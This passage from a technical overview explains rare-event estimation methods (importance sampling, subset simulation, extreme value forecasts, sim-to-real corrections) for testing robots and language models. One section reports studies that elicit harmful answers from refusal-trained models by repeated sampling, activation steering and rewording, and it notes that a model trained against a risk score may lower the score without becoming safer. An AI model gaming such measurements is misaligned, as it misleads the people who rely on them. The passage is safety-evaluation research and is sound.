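| 8 | almost 100% | 1.1 million |
| 9 | almost 100% | 92 million |

When the sampling distribution is centred at 9, nearly every draw is a failure, but the estimate is worse than without importance sampling. This is because most real failures lie just above 4, where the distribution almost never produces samples.

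*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) splits the relative variance of a single run into two terms. The first reflects how scarce failures are, and equals (1 − r)/r, where r is the share of the campaign's runs that fail. The second measures how unevenly the campaign covers the failures, compared with real use. With the centre at 4, scarcity contributes 1 and unevenness 3.5. With the centre at 9, scarcity contributes almost nothing, and almost all of the error comes from unevenness.

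### When a few weights dominate

With weights, the effective sample size of the failed runs replaces the number of failures, k, in the 1/√k rule for the relative error:

ESS = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

The effective sample size equals the number of failures if all the weights are equal, and is close to 1 if one weight is much larger than the rest. The 450 draws centred at 4 contain about 225 failures with an effective sample size of about 82, which gives a relative error of 11%, close to the exact 10%.

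Suppose the invented cell's engineers make 10,000 weighted runs and 200 fail. Of the failures, 199 have a weight of 0.001 and one has a weight of 0.2. The estimate is 4 in 100,000, but half of it comes from a single run. The effective sample size is only 4, so the relative error is about 50% despite the 200 failures. That run's large weight means that the campaign has undersampled a fairly common kind of failure. The engineers should look at its settings, sample more runs like it, and estimate θ again from fresh runs.

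A low effective sample size can mean that the estimate is far worse than its standard error suggests. With 450 draws centred at 9, the estimate would typically be about 10,000 times too small, and one draw would supply most of it. The standard error calculated from those draws would be about as large as the estimate, so the true value would be thousands of standard errors above the estimate. Yang and colleagues explain that the campaign undersamples the failures that would contribute most to the variance, so these failures are usually missing from the data used to calculate it.

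### Finding a good sampling distribution

When the conditions follow a normal distribution, a natural centre for the sampling distribution is the most likely setting at which the system fails. In the textbook case, this setting is 4. *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2020) finds such points by exact optimisation for networks built from piecewise linear functions. Most simulators are too complicated for exact optimisation, so engineers have to learn the sampling distribution from runs.

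The cross-entropy method does so in rounds. As Gao and Karniadakis (2025) explain in *Safe Cross-Entropy-Based Importance Sampling for Rare Event Simulations*, it picks a family of distributions and looks for the member closest to the ideal, zero-variance one. That search needs failures to learn from, and early rounds contain none, so the method sets itself easier targets on the way. In the textbook case, with 1,000 draws a round, it would go roughly like this:

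1. Draw from the standard normal distribution. Probably no draw exceeds 4, but the highest tenth exceed 1.28. Their average, about 1.75, becomes the new centre.
2. Draw from the normal distribution centred at 1.75. The highest tenth now exceed 3.0. Their average, weighted by w(x) so that it reflects the original distribution, is about 3.3.
3. Draw from the distribution centred at 3.3. About a quarter of the draws exceed 4, so the real target is within reach. The weighted average of those draws is about 4.2.
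4. Draw a fresh sample from the distribution centred at 4.2 and calculate the estimate.

The search takes 3,000 draws and the estimate another 450, together about a thousandth of the number ordinary sampling needs. The basic method uses only the best tenth of the draws in each round. An improved version replaces the pass-or-fail outcome with a smooth score, so that every draw contributes. Gao and Karniadakis report that both can become slow and unstable at very small probabilities, because the usual families of distributions have thin tails and rarely produce draws far from their centres. They add a heavy-tailed component, which samples widely at first and supplies a smaller share of the draws in later rounds.

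If each simulation takes hours, even 3,000 runs may be too many. Engineers can then fit a surrogate model, a statistical approximation of the simulator that runs much faster. Renganathan and Booth use a Gaussian process, which predicts the simulator's score at an untried setting and the uncertainty of that prediction. Together these give a probability that the setting fails. They sample settings in proportion to this probability multiplied by how common the setting is in real use, run the real simulator there, and refit the surrogate. They aim to use hundreds of simulator runs instead of the thousands other methods need. They use the surrogate only to choose the runs and identify failures from the real simulator's results, so an inaccurate surrogate makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, as long as the sampling can reach every failure.

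### Rare outputs of a language model

A language model can also fail by chance on a fixed query, because it usually picks each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to several models trained to refuse them. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next token, it gave a harmful response to 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times, picking tokens partly at random, it gave at least one harmful response to 74% of them.

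To estimate such probabilities with fewer responses, the team made an unsafe copy of each model by adding a fixed vector to its internal activations, and sampled responses from the copy. They weighted each response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. A very unsafe copy would produce harmful text that the original would almost never write, so the team blended the two models' token probabilities and switched back to the original model after a set number of tokens. They used the cross-entropy method to choose the strength of the vector, the proportions of the blend and the switching point.

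Estimates from 1,000 weighted responses generally agreed with counts from 10,000 ordinary ones, and overall the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer responses. The comparison excluded every query with an ordinary count of zero. It therefore supports the method only for rates down to about 1 in 10,000, but some reported estimates are far lower, including one of 5 in a trillion.

Angell and colleagues also had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to trick the target model. For one request, the most dangerous rewording raised the harmful share of Phi-4's responses from about one in a million to 19%. A precise probability for one wording is therefore a poor guide to real use. Developers also need the operational profile, which here is the distribution of wordings users will choose.

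Yang and colleagues estimate the probabilities of even rarer events. They retrain a copy of the model to produce the event more often, while penalizing large departures from the original. They tested the method on over 300 artificial events whose probabilities they could establish independently, some as low as 1 in a billion. For one family of events with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting the retraining. On GPT-2, a small model from 2019, they used 128 samples per estimate, and 95% of repeated estimates for events rarer than 1 in 10 million fell within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. These estimates are crude, but ordinary sampling would need tens of millions of outputs to produce even one such event.

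Long outputs make importance sampling harder, because a response's weight is the product of one probability ratio per token. If an altered copy of the model makes each of 200 tokens only 5% more likely than the original does, the response's weight is about 1/17,000. Small mismatches can therefore let a few responses dominate the estimate. A robot simulation that draws new random numbers at every time step has the same problem if engineers alter the odds at each step.

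### Approaching the failure in stages

Splitting avoids weights by dividing a rare event into a chain of more common ones. To reach a probability of one in a million, engineers can take six steps that each have a probability of one in ten:

P(failure) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 given step 1) × … × P(step 6 given step 5)

Like an optimiser, the method needs a score for how close a run came to failing, such as the smallest gap between the person and the moving arm, less the protective distance. Subset simulation, a common form of splitting, then works as follows:

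1. Draw 1,000 runs from the operational profile and keep the 100 with the smallest gaps. The largest gap among them, say 40 centimetres, becomes the first threshold.
2. Make small random changes to the settings of the 100 survivors to produce 900 new runs. Reject any change that takes a run back above the threshold, and repeat the previous run in its place.
3. Keep the 100 runs with the smallest gaps out of this new thousand, which gives a tighter threshold, and repeat.
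4. Stop when at least a tenth of the runs are failures. If this happens in the sixth thousand and 120 of them fail, the estimate is 0.1⁵ × 0.12, or 1.2 in a million.

The changes in the second step follow a rule called Markov chain Monte Carlo. The rule enforces the threshold and accepts a move to a less common setting only some of the time, in proportion to how common that setting is in real use relative to the current one. Without this rule, the runs would drift towards strange settings, as they do under an optimiser, and the shares would no longer be probabilities.

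López and Azarbahram (2026), in *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks*, give an approximate relative variance for splitting methods. With M runs at each step and a probability pₖ of passing step k, it is

Σ (1 − pₖ) / (pₖ M)

Six steps of one in ten with 1,000 runs each give a squared relative error of 6 × 0.009 = 0.054, or a relative error of about 23%. The procedure takes 5,500 simulations, because each step after the first reuses 100 survivors. Ordinary sampling would need over 18 million runs for the same precision. The number of simulations grows with the logarithm of 1/θ instead of with 1/θ, as *SCARCE* (2026) explains, so going from one in a million to one in a billion takes only three more steps.

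The formula also helps with choosing the step probabilities. *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* (2026) warns against making them so small that each step is itself a rare-event problem, or so large that too many steps are needed. With about 6,000 runs in all, six steps of one in ten would give an error of 23%, compared with 39% for three steps of one in a hundred and 26% for twenty steps of one in two.

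These error estimates are too low because the formula treats the runs as independent, but runs descended from the same survivor resemble one another, as did the runs that shared a scene. If this triples the variance at every step after the first, the error for the six steps rises from 23% to 38%. Repeating the whole procedure several times with new seeds gives a more realistic estimate of the error.

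Another form of splitting suits events that develop over time. López and Azarbahram, who apply it to wireless networks, save the simulator's complete state whenever a run crosses a threshold, then restart many copies from the saved states with new random numbers. In the robot cell, each copy would start with the hand already near the arm and differ only in what happened next. This works only if the engineers can pause the simulator and restart it from any moment. If no copy reaches the next threshold, the algorithm returns an estimate of zero, so the problem is at least easy to notice.

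Engineers already use subset simulation to test automated vehicles. In *From Research to Practice* (2026), practitioners said its main limitation was handling scenarios with very many variables. Subset simulation also works on language models whose internals are hidden. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) applied it to twelve models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to estimate how often a prompt leads to extremely long output. They needed as few as 200 prompts per estimate.

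Eshra and colleagues generated prompts by a fixed rule from a short list of normally distributed numbers, so that changing the numbers slightly also changes the string of tokens slightly. The resulting probabilities apply to that artificial distribution of prompts, and they say these are useful for comparing models under the same conditions but do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

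### Extrapolating from the highest scores

Sometimes the event is too rare even for these methods, or developers have only a fixed set of test queries. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that one random response shows the behaviour. A set of 1,000 queries might produce no bad response and still contain queries with elicitation probabilities of 1 in 10,000. They extrapolate from the queries with the highest probabilities to estimate how high the worst one will be among the far larger number of queries in deployment.

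They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. Let S(ψ) be the fraction of queries that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, finds that the highest values in large samples tend to follow one of three patterns. If the pattern is the one named after Emil Gumbel, then for high scores

log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

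which is a straight line. Jones and colleagues fit it to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it until S reaches 1/n, where n is the number of queries expected in deployment.

In an invented example, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. A straight line means that it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries, so the worst query in 10,000 should have a probability of about 10^(−2.67), or 0.2%, and the worst in 100,000 about 10^(−1.78), or 1.7%.

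In the main experiments, the behaviour was giving a particular piece of dangerous information about one of 19 chemical and biological subjects. When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Over a wider range of test and deployment sizes, the share was 72%, and some misses were large enough to bring the average error to a factor of about 50.

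The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. A forecast that is too low makes a model look safer than it is. The bell curve describes typical queries well, but its shape in the middle provides little information about its extremes.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, divide the forecast's error into three parts:

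- **Chance variation in the highest scores.** With ten scores and the usual way of placing them on the graph, this makes the forecast too high on average, which fits the 34% figure.
- **Curvature.** If the true relationship bends, a straight line can be too high or too low, and ten points may not reveal the bend.
- **A missing kind of query.** If the test set happens to contain none of some rare and dangerous kind, the line describes only the other queries, and the forecast is too low.

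The last of these can be severe. If one query in 5,000 belongs to a dangerous kind, a test set of 900 has an 84% chance of containing none, while a deployment of 90,000 will contain about 18. Fitting the line differently can't recover information that is missing from the 900 queries.

Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic, counting a response as a failure if it began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. These results may differ from the earlier ones because of the queries. Jones and colleagues generated the queries on each subject from a single instruction, so they were probably more alike than prompts written by many different people.

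Schwarzer and Niekum address this by retraining the model until its highest scores follow a straight line. In two artificial settings, this reduced the squared error of the forecast by factors of 14 and 60. The method requires changing the model, though, and they caution that a model trained against a risk score may lower its score without becoming safer. They therefore suggest checking the model with measurements not used in training.

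Angell and colleagues combined their weighted estimates with extreme value theory and reported reliable forecasts for unseen queries. This evaluation is less demanding than it sounds. The unseen set was only about 2.3 times as large as the test set, and both contained rewordings of the same 309 requests, so the unseen set could not include a new kind of request.

### Failures in a region that no run reaches

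The same weakness affects importance sampling and splitting, and the usual diagnostics don't reveal it. Suppose that in the textbook case a value below −3.5 is also a failure. The true failure probability is then about 26 in 100,000, most of it from the new region. The engineers know only about the failures above 4 and make 450 draws centred there. They get an estimate of about 3.2 in 100,000, with a standard error of 10% and an effective sample size of about 82. The estimate is only about an eighth of the true probability, even though the standard error and effective sample size look healthy.

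The chance that any of the 450 draws lands below −3.5 is about 1 in 70 billion. If one did, it would have a weight of at least 3.6 billion, and the estimated probability would be in the millions. In theory, the estimate is correct on average because these impossibly high results balance the many low ones. Bai and colleagues describe the same extreme error when a sampling distribution covers only one of two separate failure regions. They avoid it by finding the most likely point in each region and mixing distributions centred at those points, which requires knowing the regions' boundaries.

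Adaptive methods tend to settle on whichever failure region they find first. Helal and Elvira (2025), in *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability*, point out that some versions of subset simulation move a single sampling distribution towards the best run so far, and so converge on one kind of failure. Their method moves several distributions at once and weights each run against the whole mixture. It can still only move towards a failure if the score changes as runs get closer to it. If a glove that the network can't see appears in one cycle in 10,000, a first step of 1,000 runs has a 90% chance of missing it. The small gaps that guide the later steps will then come from fast reaches and dim light, and the runs may never include the glove.

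The training signal that Yang and colleagues use to find failures can similarly leave out one way of failing. The retrained copy may then almost never fail in that way, and no penalty on the weights can bring those failures back. A signal that also favours some harmless outputs only wastes runs.

A partial safeguard is to keep drawing some of the runs from the operational profile itself. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, draw a share α of the runs from the distribution that targets failures and the rest from the profile. No weight can then exceed W = 1/(1 − α), or 2 if the shares are equal. With this limit they derive an upper bound on θ that holds with confidence 1 − β for any number of runs, however badly the engineers chose the targeted distribution:

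θ̂ + √(2V ln(2/β)/n) + 7W ln(2/β)/(3(n − 1))

Here V is the variance of the weighted outcomes in the sample. In a simulated test of cruise control, the gap between this bound and the true failure probability shrank roughly in proportion to 1/n, compared with 1/√n for the standard bound on ordinary runs.

For very rare failures, however, the last term is large. With a true θ of 1 in 100,000, a million runs, equal shares and 95% confidence, the bound is about 2.7 in 100,000 even with an ideal targeted distribution. A million ordinary runs would produce about ten failures and a tighter bound of 1.7 in 100,000. The weighted bound is looser because it must allow for a failure region that only the ordinary half of the runs could reach. The weighted bound becomes tighter at about 10 million runs, when ordinary sampling already estimates θ to within 10%.

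## Correcting simulated failure rates with real trials

With enough runs and suitable weights, engineers can estimate the component's failure probability in the simulator very precisely. The rate in the factory will differ because simulated light, friction and people are approximations. Only real trials can measure the difference directly, but they are slow and expensive, so engineers want to learn as much as possible from each one.

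### Three parts of the error

Let θₛ be the failure probability in the simulator and θᵣ the one in reality, with hats marking the estimates. Zhao and colleagues split the difference between the two estimates into three parts:

θ̂ₛ − θ̂ᵣ = (θ̂ₛ − θₛ) + (θₛ − θᵣ) + (θᵣ − θ̂ᵣ)

The difference between the failure rates measured in simulation and in real trials has three parts. The first is sampling error in the simulation, which shrinks as engineers add runs. The second is the simulation gap, which stays the same until someone changes the simulator. The third is sampling error in the real trials, which shrinks only with more real trials. The same three parts apply to simulated deployments of language models, where the main approximation is the imitated users.

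In the invented robot cell, fresh runs of the early network gave a failure probability of 0.165%, with a standard error of 0.016 percentage points. A hundred times as many runs would cut the standard error to 0.0016 points. But if the simulated images are sharper than the real camera's, a partly hidden hand might lead to the risk event in 6% of real cycles instead of 3%. The real failure probability would then be about 0.225%, and the extra runs would only narrow the interval around 0.165%.

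A gap between simulated and real failure rates can have several causes, and each needs a different fix. *Physical AI* (2026), an overview of robot learning, separates errors in the simulated physics, such as wrong friction, from a poor match between the simulated situations and those the robot meets. It also notes that the simulator's test for success may not match success in reality. For example, a simulator may count a part as inserted because it reached the right depth, even though it would not hold in a real fixture.

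### Few driving studies compare verdicts

Measurements of the gap between simulation and reality are best documented in driving research. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) classified 235 studies that measure the gap or try to reduce it. Of these, 132 made a direct or matched comparison between simulation and reality. Most of the measurements concerned images and other sensor data (107 studies) or the vehicle's path and speed (96). Only 34 studies reported a safety outcome such as collisions, and only eight reported a pass/fail or disengagement rate.

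Sensor comparisons help find faults in a simulator, but they don't show whether its verdicts are right. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that better images may leave the car's behaviour unchanged, while a small timing error can turn a pass into a failure when the car is close to a braking threshold. Only 61 studies used more than one of the four main kinds of measurement, and it is unclear from the mapping how many of those traced a discrepancy to a changed verdict.

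A simulator gives false confidence when the system passes in simulation but fails in reality, and a false alarm when the reverse happens. False confidence is the more important error because it can lead to someone being hurt, while a false alarm wastes engineers' time. A single figure for agreement doesn't show how often each error occurs. Lambertenghi and colleagues call for benchmarks that run the same scenarios in simulation and in reality and publish the full table of verdicts.

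Simulators that are themselves trained networks seem prone to overestimating success. *DreamTrue* (2026) tested models that generate video of what a robot's actions would lead to, with a physics simulator standing in for reality. The line fitted to the older models' results was almost exact for tasks that always succeed, but it predicted about 9% success for tasks that never do. The models had shown completed tasks after failed grasps. Such errors would mislead a safety engineer because they are largest where the robot fails most.

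### Checking whether two failure rates agree

Zhao and colleagues propose a check that they call risk estimation fidelity. Engineers choose a tolerance ε and a small error probability α, and accept the simulator if

Pr(|θ̂ₛ − θ̂ᵣ| < ε) > 1 − α

In their worked example, a simulator passes if there is at least a 95% probability that its near-miss rate is within 2 percentage points of the rate on the road. A car has 17 near-misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 comparable simulated ones (2.25%). The difference is 1.15 points, with a standard error of 0.88 points. Under a normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation, the probability that the difference is within 2 points is 83%, so the simulator fails.

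The engineers first try more runs. With 102 near-misses in 4,000 simulated scenarios, the probability rises from 0.83 to 0.91, which is still too low. Nearly all of that rise comes from a chance increase in the simulated rate, from 2.25% to 2.55%. Had the rate stayed at 2.25%, doubling the runs would have raised the probability only to 0.84, and an unlimited number would have raised it only to 0.85, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 500 road scenarios.

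So they improve the simulator. The new version gives 58 near-misses in 2,000 scenarios (2.9%), and the probability just exceeds 0.95. They then run 50,000 scenarios, see 1,415 near-misses, and calculate a 95% interval of 2.69% to 2.98% for the near-miss rate.

The simulation interval of 2.69% to 2.98% excludes the road estimate of 3.4%. The two can differ without contradiction because the interval covers only sampling error in simulation, and so describes only the simulated near-miss rate, θₛ. The exact interval for the road data runs from about 2.0% to 5.4%, more than ten times as wide. Using the simulation interval in a risk model as the car's real near-miss rate would overstate how precisely that rate is known.

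The check has other weaknesses, some of which Zhao and colleagues raise. Two similar rates can come from quite different failures. A tolerance of 2 points is far too loose for an event with a probability of 0.2%. If the event is so rare that neither set of scenarios contains one, both estimated variances are zero and the formula returns complete agreement. Engineers who keep adjusting the simulator against the same 500 road scenarios until it passes may only be fitting it to the quirks of those scenarios. Using a fresh set would guard against that.

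This check is at least hard to pass with little data when events are common. Some other tests are easier to pass with less data. *Measuring Asset and Scene Reconstruction Effects in Real-to-Sim Robot Evaluation* (2026) compares twenty simulated and twenty real trials in each condition and labels the condition consistent with reality if the 95% interval for the difference includes zero. For a pass/fail task with a success rate around 70%, that interval would extend about 28 percentage points either side of the observed difference. A simulator that was wrong by 20 points would usually pass, and would pass even more often with fewer trials.

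### Correcting the rate with paired trials

Adding the measured gap between the simulated and road failure rates to the simulated rate gives the road estimate again, with all of its uncertainty. In the road example, the simulated rate is 2.83% and the measured gap is 3.4 − 2.83, or 0.57 points, so the corrected rate is 3.4%, and the 50,000 simulated scenarios have contributed nothing to it.

They can contribute if each real trial has a simulated twin. Let Y be the outcome of a real trial (1 for the event, 0 otherwise) and f the outcome of a simulated run under the same conditions. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so

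θᵣ = E[Y] = E[f] + E[Y − f]

Simulation alone can estimate the first term, using as many runs as the engineers like. The second term is the average correction, which takes n paired trials. With N further simulated runs, the estimate is

θ̂ = (average of f over the N runs) + (average of Y − f over the n pairs)

This is prediction-powered inference, which also serves to correct the scores of model graders, with the simulator now in the grader's place. The estimate is right on average however bad the simulator is, provided that the conditions of both the pairs and the further runs are random draws from the operational profile. Its variance is

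Var(f)/N + Var(Y − f)/n

When N is large, the first term is close to zero, so the method is more precise than real trials alone if Y − f varies less than Y does. This happens when the simulator usually gets individual trials right or is wrong by a constant amount.

Suppose the engineers of the invented cell run 200 real cycles with a padded dummy hand, under randomly drawn conditions, and also simulate each cycle. Risk events are too rare to compare over 200 cycles, so the engineers count near-misses, which are cycles where the gap comes within 10 centimetres of the protective distance.

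| | Near-miss in the real cycle | No near-miss in the real cycle |
|---|---|---|
| **Near-miss in simulation** | 16 | 2 |
| **No near-miss in simulation** | 6 | 176 |

The real rate in these cycles is 22/200, or 11%, and the simulated rate is 18/200, or 9%. The average correction is therefore +2 percentage points. In 20,000 further simulated cycles the rate is 8%, which suggests that the 200 conditions were slightly harder than usual. The corrected estimate is 8% + 2%, or 10%.

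The corrected estimate has a standard error of 1.4 points, compared with 2.2 points for the real cycles alone. Without the simulator, the engineers would have needed about 485 real cycles to do as well. Six of the eight disagreements in the table are cases of false confidence, so the simulator errs mostly on the dangerous side.

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) applies the method, under the name SureSim, to a robot arm that picks up objects and puts them down. The team collected about 120 real objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and generated a 3D model of each from a single photograph. They tested how well one control program, trained only to put a tomato on a plate, handled the other objects. Each pair consisted of the average score from five real attempts and the average from 100 simulated ones.

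With 60 pairs and 700 further simulated objects, SureSim's 90% interval for the average score was 0.16 wide, compared with 0.187 for real trials alone. SureSim needed over 25% fewer real trials to reach an interval of the same width, and over 20% fewer when testing a second control program.

The team's guarantee requires the paired objects and the additional objects to come from the same distribution. In the experiments, the additional objects came from an online library, filtered to resemble the real ones. If the library's objects were easier to grip than the real ones, the simulated average would be too high and the pairs could not correct it.

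### Scaling the correction

Adding the whole of Y − f is not always best. If the simulator is only loosely related to reality, its outcomes add noise, and engineers should give them less weight. The method of control variates multiplies the simulated outcomes by a factor β:

θ̂ = (average of Y − βf over the n pairs) + β × (average of f over the k further runs)

With β = 1 this is the paired correction above, and with β = 0 it ignores the simulator. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, derive the best value, which is k/(k + n) times the covariance of Y and f divided by the variance of f. The variance of the estimate is then

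(1/n) × (1 − ρ² k/(k + n)) × Var(Y)

where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated outcomes in the same trial. For the invented cell's near-misses, ρ is 0.78 and the best β is about 0.85. The estimate becomes 10.2%, and the 200 pairs do the work of about 510 real cycles instead of 485.

Luo and colleagues tested the method on a self-driving car with a simulator that reconstructs recorded road scenes. For the closest distance to another vehicle at intersections, the correlation was 0.995. Together, 138 paired scenes and 781 additional simulated scenes gave as precise an estimate as 807 real scenes would have given alone. That is close to the maximum of 919 (138 + 781), because even at a correlation of 1, each simulated scene could count for no more than one real scene.

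The best β is unknown in practice, so engineers usually estimate it from the same pairs. Badithela and colleagues object that the resulting intervals are not guaranteed to be valid in small samples, because the estimated variance can be too low. When they used one simulator setting in place of reality, the control-variate intervals contained the true value less often as they added simulated runs. SureSim's intervals are valid at any sample size, but this guarantee reduces the possible saving.

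### Why the savings differ so much

With unlimited simulation, each pair is worth 1/(1 − ρ²) real trials.

| Correlation between paired outcomes | Real trials that one pair is worth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 |
| 0.7 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 |
| 0.995 | 100 |

In SureSim's two successful experiments, the correlations between simulated and real results were 0.72 and 0.59. In a third, the correlation was about −0.05 and the simulator did not reduce the number of real trials needed. The third experiment differed from the second only in leaving out one of the four starting positions. That position was hard both in reality and in simulation, so it had supplied much of the variation that the simulator could predict. Among the three easier positions, the simulator did not help predict which attempts would fail.

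Correlation therefore depends on the range of conditions and on chance, as well as on the simulator. Suppose that every cycle has the same 10% probability of a near-miss, both in reality and in simulation. The simulator then gives the correct rate, but the correlation is zero because nobody can predict which cycles will have a near-miss. Badithela and colleagues reduced this kind of noise by using the same random seed for the real and simulated attempts and averaging 20 simulated attempts from slightly different starting points.

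*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 between the average success rates of six control programs in a learned simulator and in reality. Such a simulator is good for ranking programs. But the paired correction depends on how well simulated and real outcomes correlate across one program's 90 sessions, and the 0.983 figure is little evidence that the simulator can predict which of those sessions will fail.

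The choice of measure explains much of the rest. The car's closest distance to another vehicle is a continuous quantity, and a simulator that reconstructs a recorded scene starts with the other vehicles in their recorded places. Whether a rare failure occurs is harder to reproduce. If the simulator and reality have the same low failure rate, the correlation between their pass/fail results is roughly the share of real failures that also occur in the simulated twin. A correlation of 0.995 would mean that the simulator misses only about one real failure in 200.

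A poor correlation can sometimes be improved. For a four-legged robot that had to follow speed commands, Luo and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between simulated and real tracking error, too low to usefully reduce the number of real trials needed. They then trained a small model to predict the real error from the simulated error and the command, which raised the correlation to 0.62. But the 50 pairs used for training could not also be used in the estimate, so the variance was only about 6% lower than from averaging all 200 real trials. Some of the improvement may also have come from the command rather than the simulator.

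### Rare failures defeat the correction

Suppose the engineers of the invented cell compare risk events instead of near-misses, and the real and simulated verdicts agree in all 200 pairs. The average correction and its estimated standard error are then both zero. That standard error is meaningless, like the zero-width Wald interval after no failures.

The gap between the simulated and real failure rates can't be larger than the probability that a pair disagrees, because pairs that agree contribute equally to both rates. With no disagreements in 200 pairs, the 95% upper bound on that probability is 3/200, or 1.5%. The cell's simulated failure probability is 0.165%, so the real one could still be about 1.7%, ten times as high. To show that the gap is no larger than the simulated rate, the engineers would need about 1,800 pairs without a disagreement.

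Choosing the pairs by group helps with the rarer groups. Fifty pairs in the dark without a disagreement limit the gap there to about 6 percentage points. Only 0.1% of cycles are dark, so this adds at most 0.006 points to the uncertainty in θ. A hundred pairs with a partly hidden hand limit that group's contribution to about 0.06 points. As with simulated runs, most of the effort has to go to ordinary cycles, because limiting their contribution to 0.02 points takes nearly 15,000 pairs without a disagreement, or about 250 hours at a minute per cycle.

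### Other evidence for a simulator

When engineers cannot compare failures directly, they can test the parts of the simulator that produce them. *Physical AI* recommends sending identical commands to the simulated and the real robot and comparing how they move. In the invented cell, the engineers could measure how far the arm travels after a stop signal at several speeds and loads, and compare the network's detection rate on real and simulated images of the same bench. Each test takes minutes and puts nobody at risk.

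Even if each part is sound, the whole may not be, because delays and errors can combine in ways that no separate test covers. Zhao and colleagues want to combine the trial results with evidence about the physical models and the quality of the simulator's development in one Bayesian argument, but they leave that to future work. Until a method exists, analysts have to judge how much weight to give such evidence, and the risk model should record that weight as a judgement.

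Near-miss measures give more information per trial because every cycle has a smallest gap between hand and arm, even when nothing goes wrong. Suppose that in the 200 paired cycles the real gap is on average 1.5 centimetres smaller than the simulated one, with a standard deviation of 2 centimetres. The engineers then know the average difference to within about 0.3 centimetres. They can subtract 1.5 centimetres from every simulated gap, add random scatter with the same standard deviation, and recount the cycles that breach the protective distance.

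This assumes that the shift is the same in the worst cycles as in typical ones, which is plausible for braking distance but much less so for vision. If the network fails to see a glove, the arm doesn't slow down at all, rather than slowing slightly late, and the gaps in ordinary cycles can't be used to predict this.

Confirming a result in a second simulator supports it less than it seems to, because both simulators may share the same mistaken model of light or friction. Lambertenghi and colleagues note that agreement between simulators doesn't imply agreement with reality.

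Assessment bodies already accept simulated evidence under certain conditions. According to Lambertenghi and colleagues, guidelines from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, which sets vehicle rules, recommend comparing virtual tests with physical ones and justifying any use of the simulation beyond the conditions compared. Euro NCAP, a European programme that rates car safety, also requires physical verification, but it lets manufacturers simulate perfect perception, so a pass in such a simulation provides no evidence about the learned component that finds pedestrians.

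### Guarantees across the gap

The simplest way to get a guarantee is to assume a maximum gap between the simulated and real failure rates and add it to the simulated bound. Chen and Weng (2026) point out in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* that the result is valid only if the real gap is no larger than assumed, and that a cautious assumption makes the interval wide. Their method needs neither an assumed gap nor paired trials.

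It works like a series of bets. For each candidate value μ of the real failure probability, an imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit and bets before every real trial, at odds that would be fair if μ were the true value. After a trial with outcome y, the gambler's wealth is multiplied by

1 + λ(y − μ)

where λ is the stake. If μ is the true value, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The engineers discard every μ against which it does reach 20, and the values that remain form a 95% interval, however often they look at the results.

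The method uses simulators only to choose the stakes of its bets. Engineers can include many simulators, and the method shifts weight towards those whose predictions match the real outcomes. Bad simulators lead to bad bets and a wide interval, but the interval remains valid. In tests on artificial data and real robots, the intervals were on average 52% narrower than those from the comparison methods, and 32% narrower with 30 or fewer trials.

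For rare failures, though, even perfect bets can lower the upper limit only so far. A clean trial can multiply the gambler's wealth by at most 1/(1 − μ), so after n clean trials the wealth is at most 1/(1 − μ)ⁿ. That maximum reaches 20 when (1 − μ)ⁿ falls to 5%, which is the same equation that gives the 3/n bound. After 200 clean real trials, the upper limit is therefore still at least 1.5%, however good the simulators are. Any method that doesn't assume the simulator is accurate has to get its evidence from real trials, and clean trials provide a limited amount of it.

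Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, bound the gap between a simple mathematical model and a detailed simulator. They bound it separately for each state of the system, so that a controller can be more conservative where the model is poor. Their bound accounts for randomness, unlike an earlier one that produced a controller that collided in 44 of 1,000 simulated runs from the same starting point. However, they assume that the detailed simulator is close to reality.

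*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) presents Dejavu, a method for testing whether a new control program trained in simulation is safe enough to replace the one in use. Dejavu uses recordings of the current program, so the new program doesn't run in the real system before approval. It weights each recording by how much more or less likely the new program would have been to take the same actions. It approves the new program only if a betting bound on the weighted harm falls below a set limit. The quality of the simulator affects how much real data the test needs but not whether its guarantee holds.

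Because updates continue indefinitely, Dejavu divides its allowed probability of error among an endless series of tests, in shares of 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, which add up to 1. When a new program passes its test, that test's share carries over to later tests. In three benchmarks with deliberately optimistic simulators, where the "real" systems were also simulated, Dejavu stayed within its total allowed error probability of 10%.

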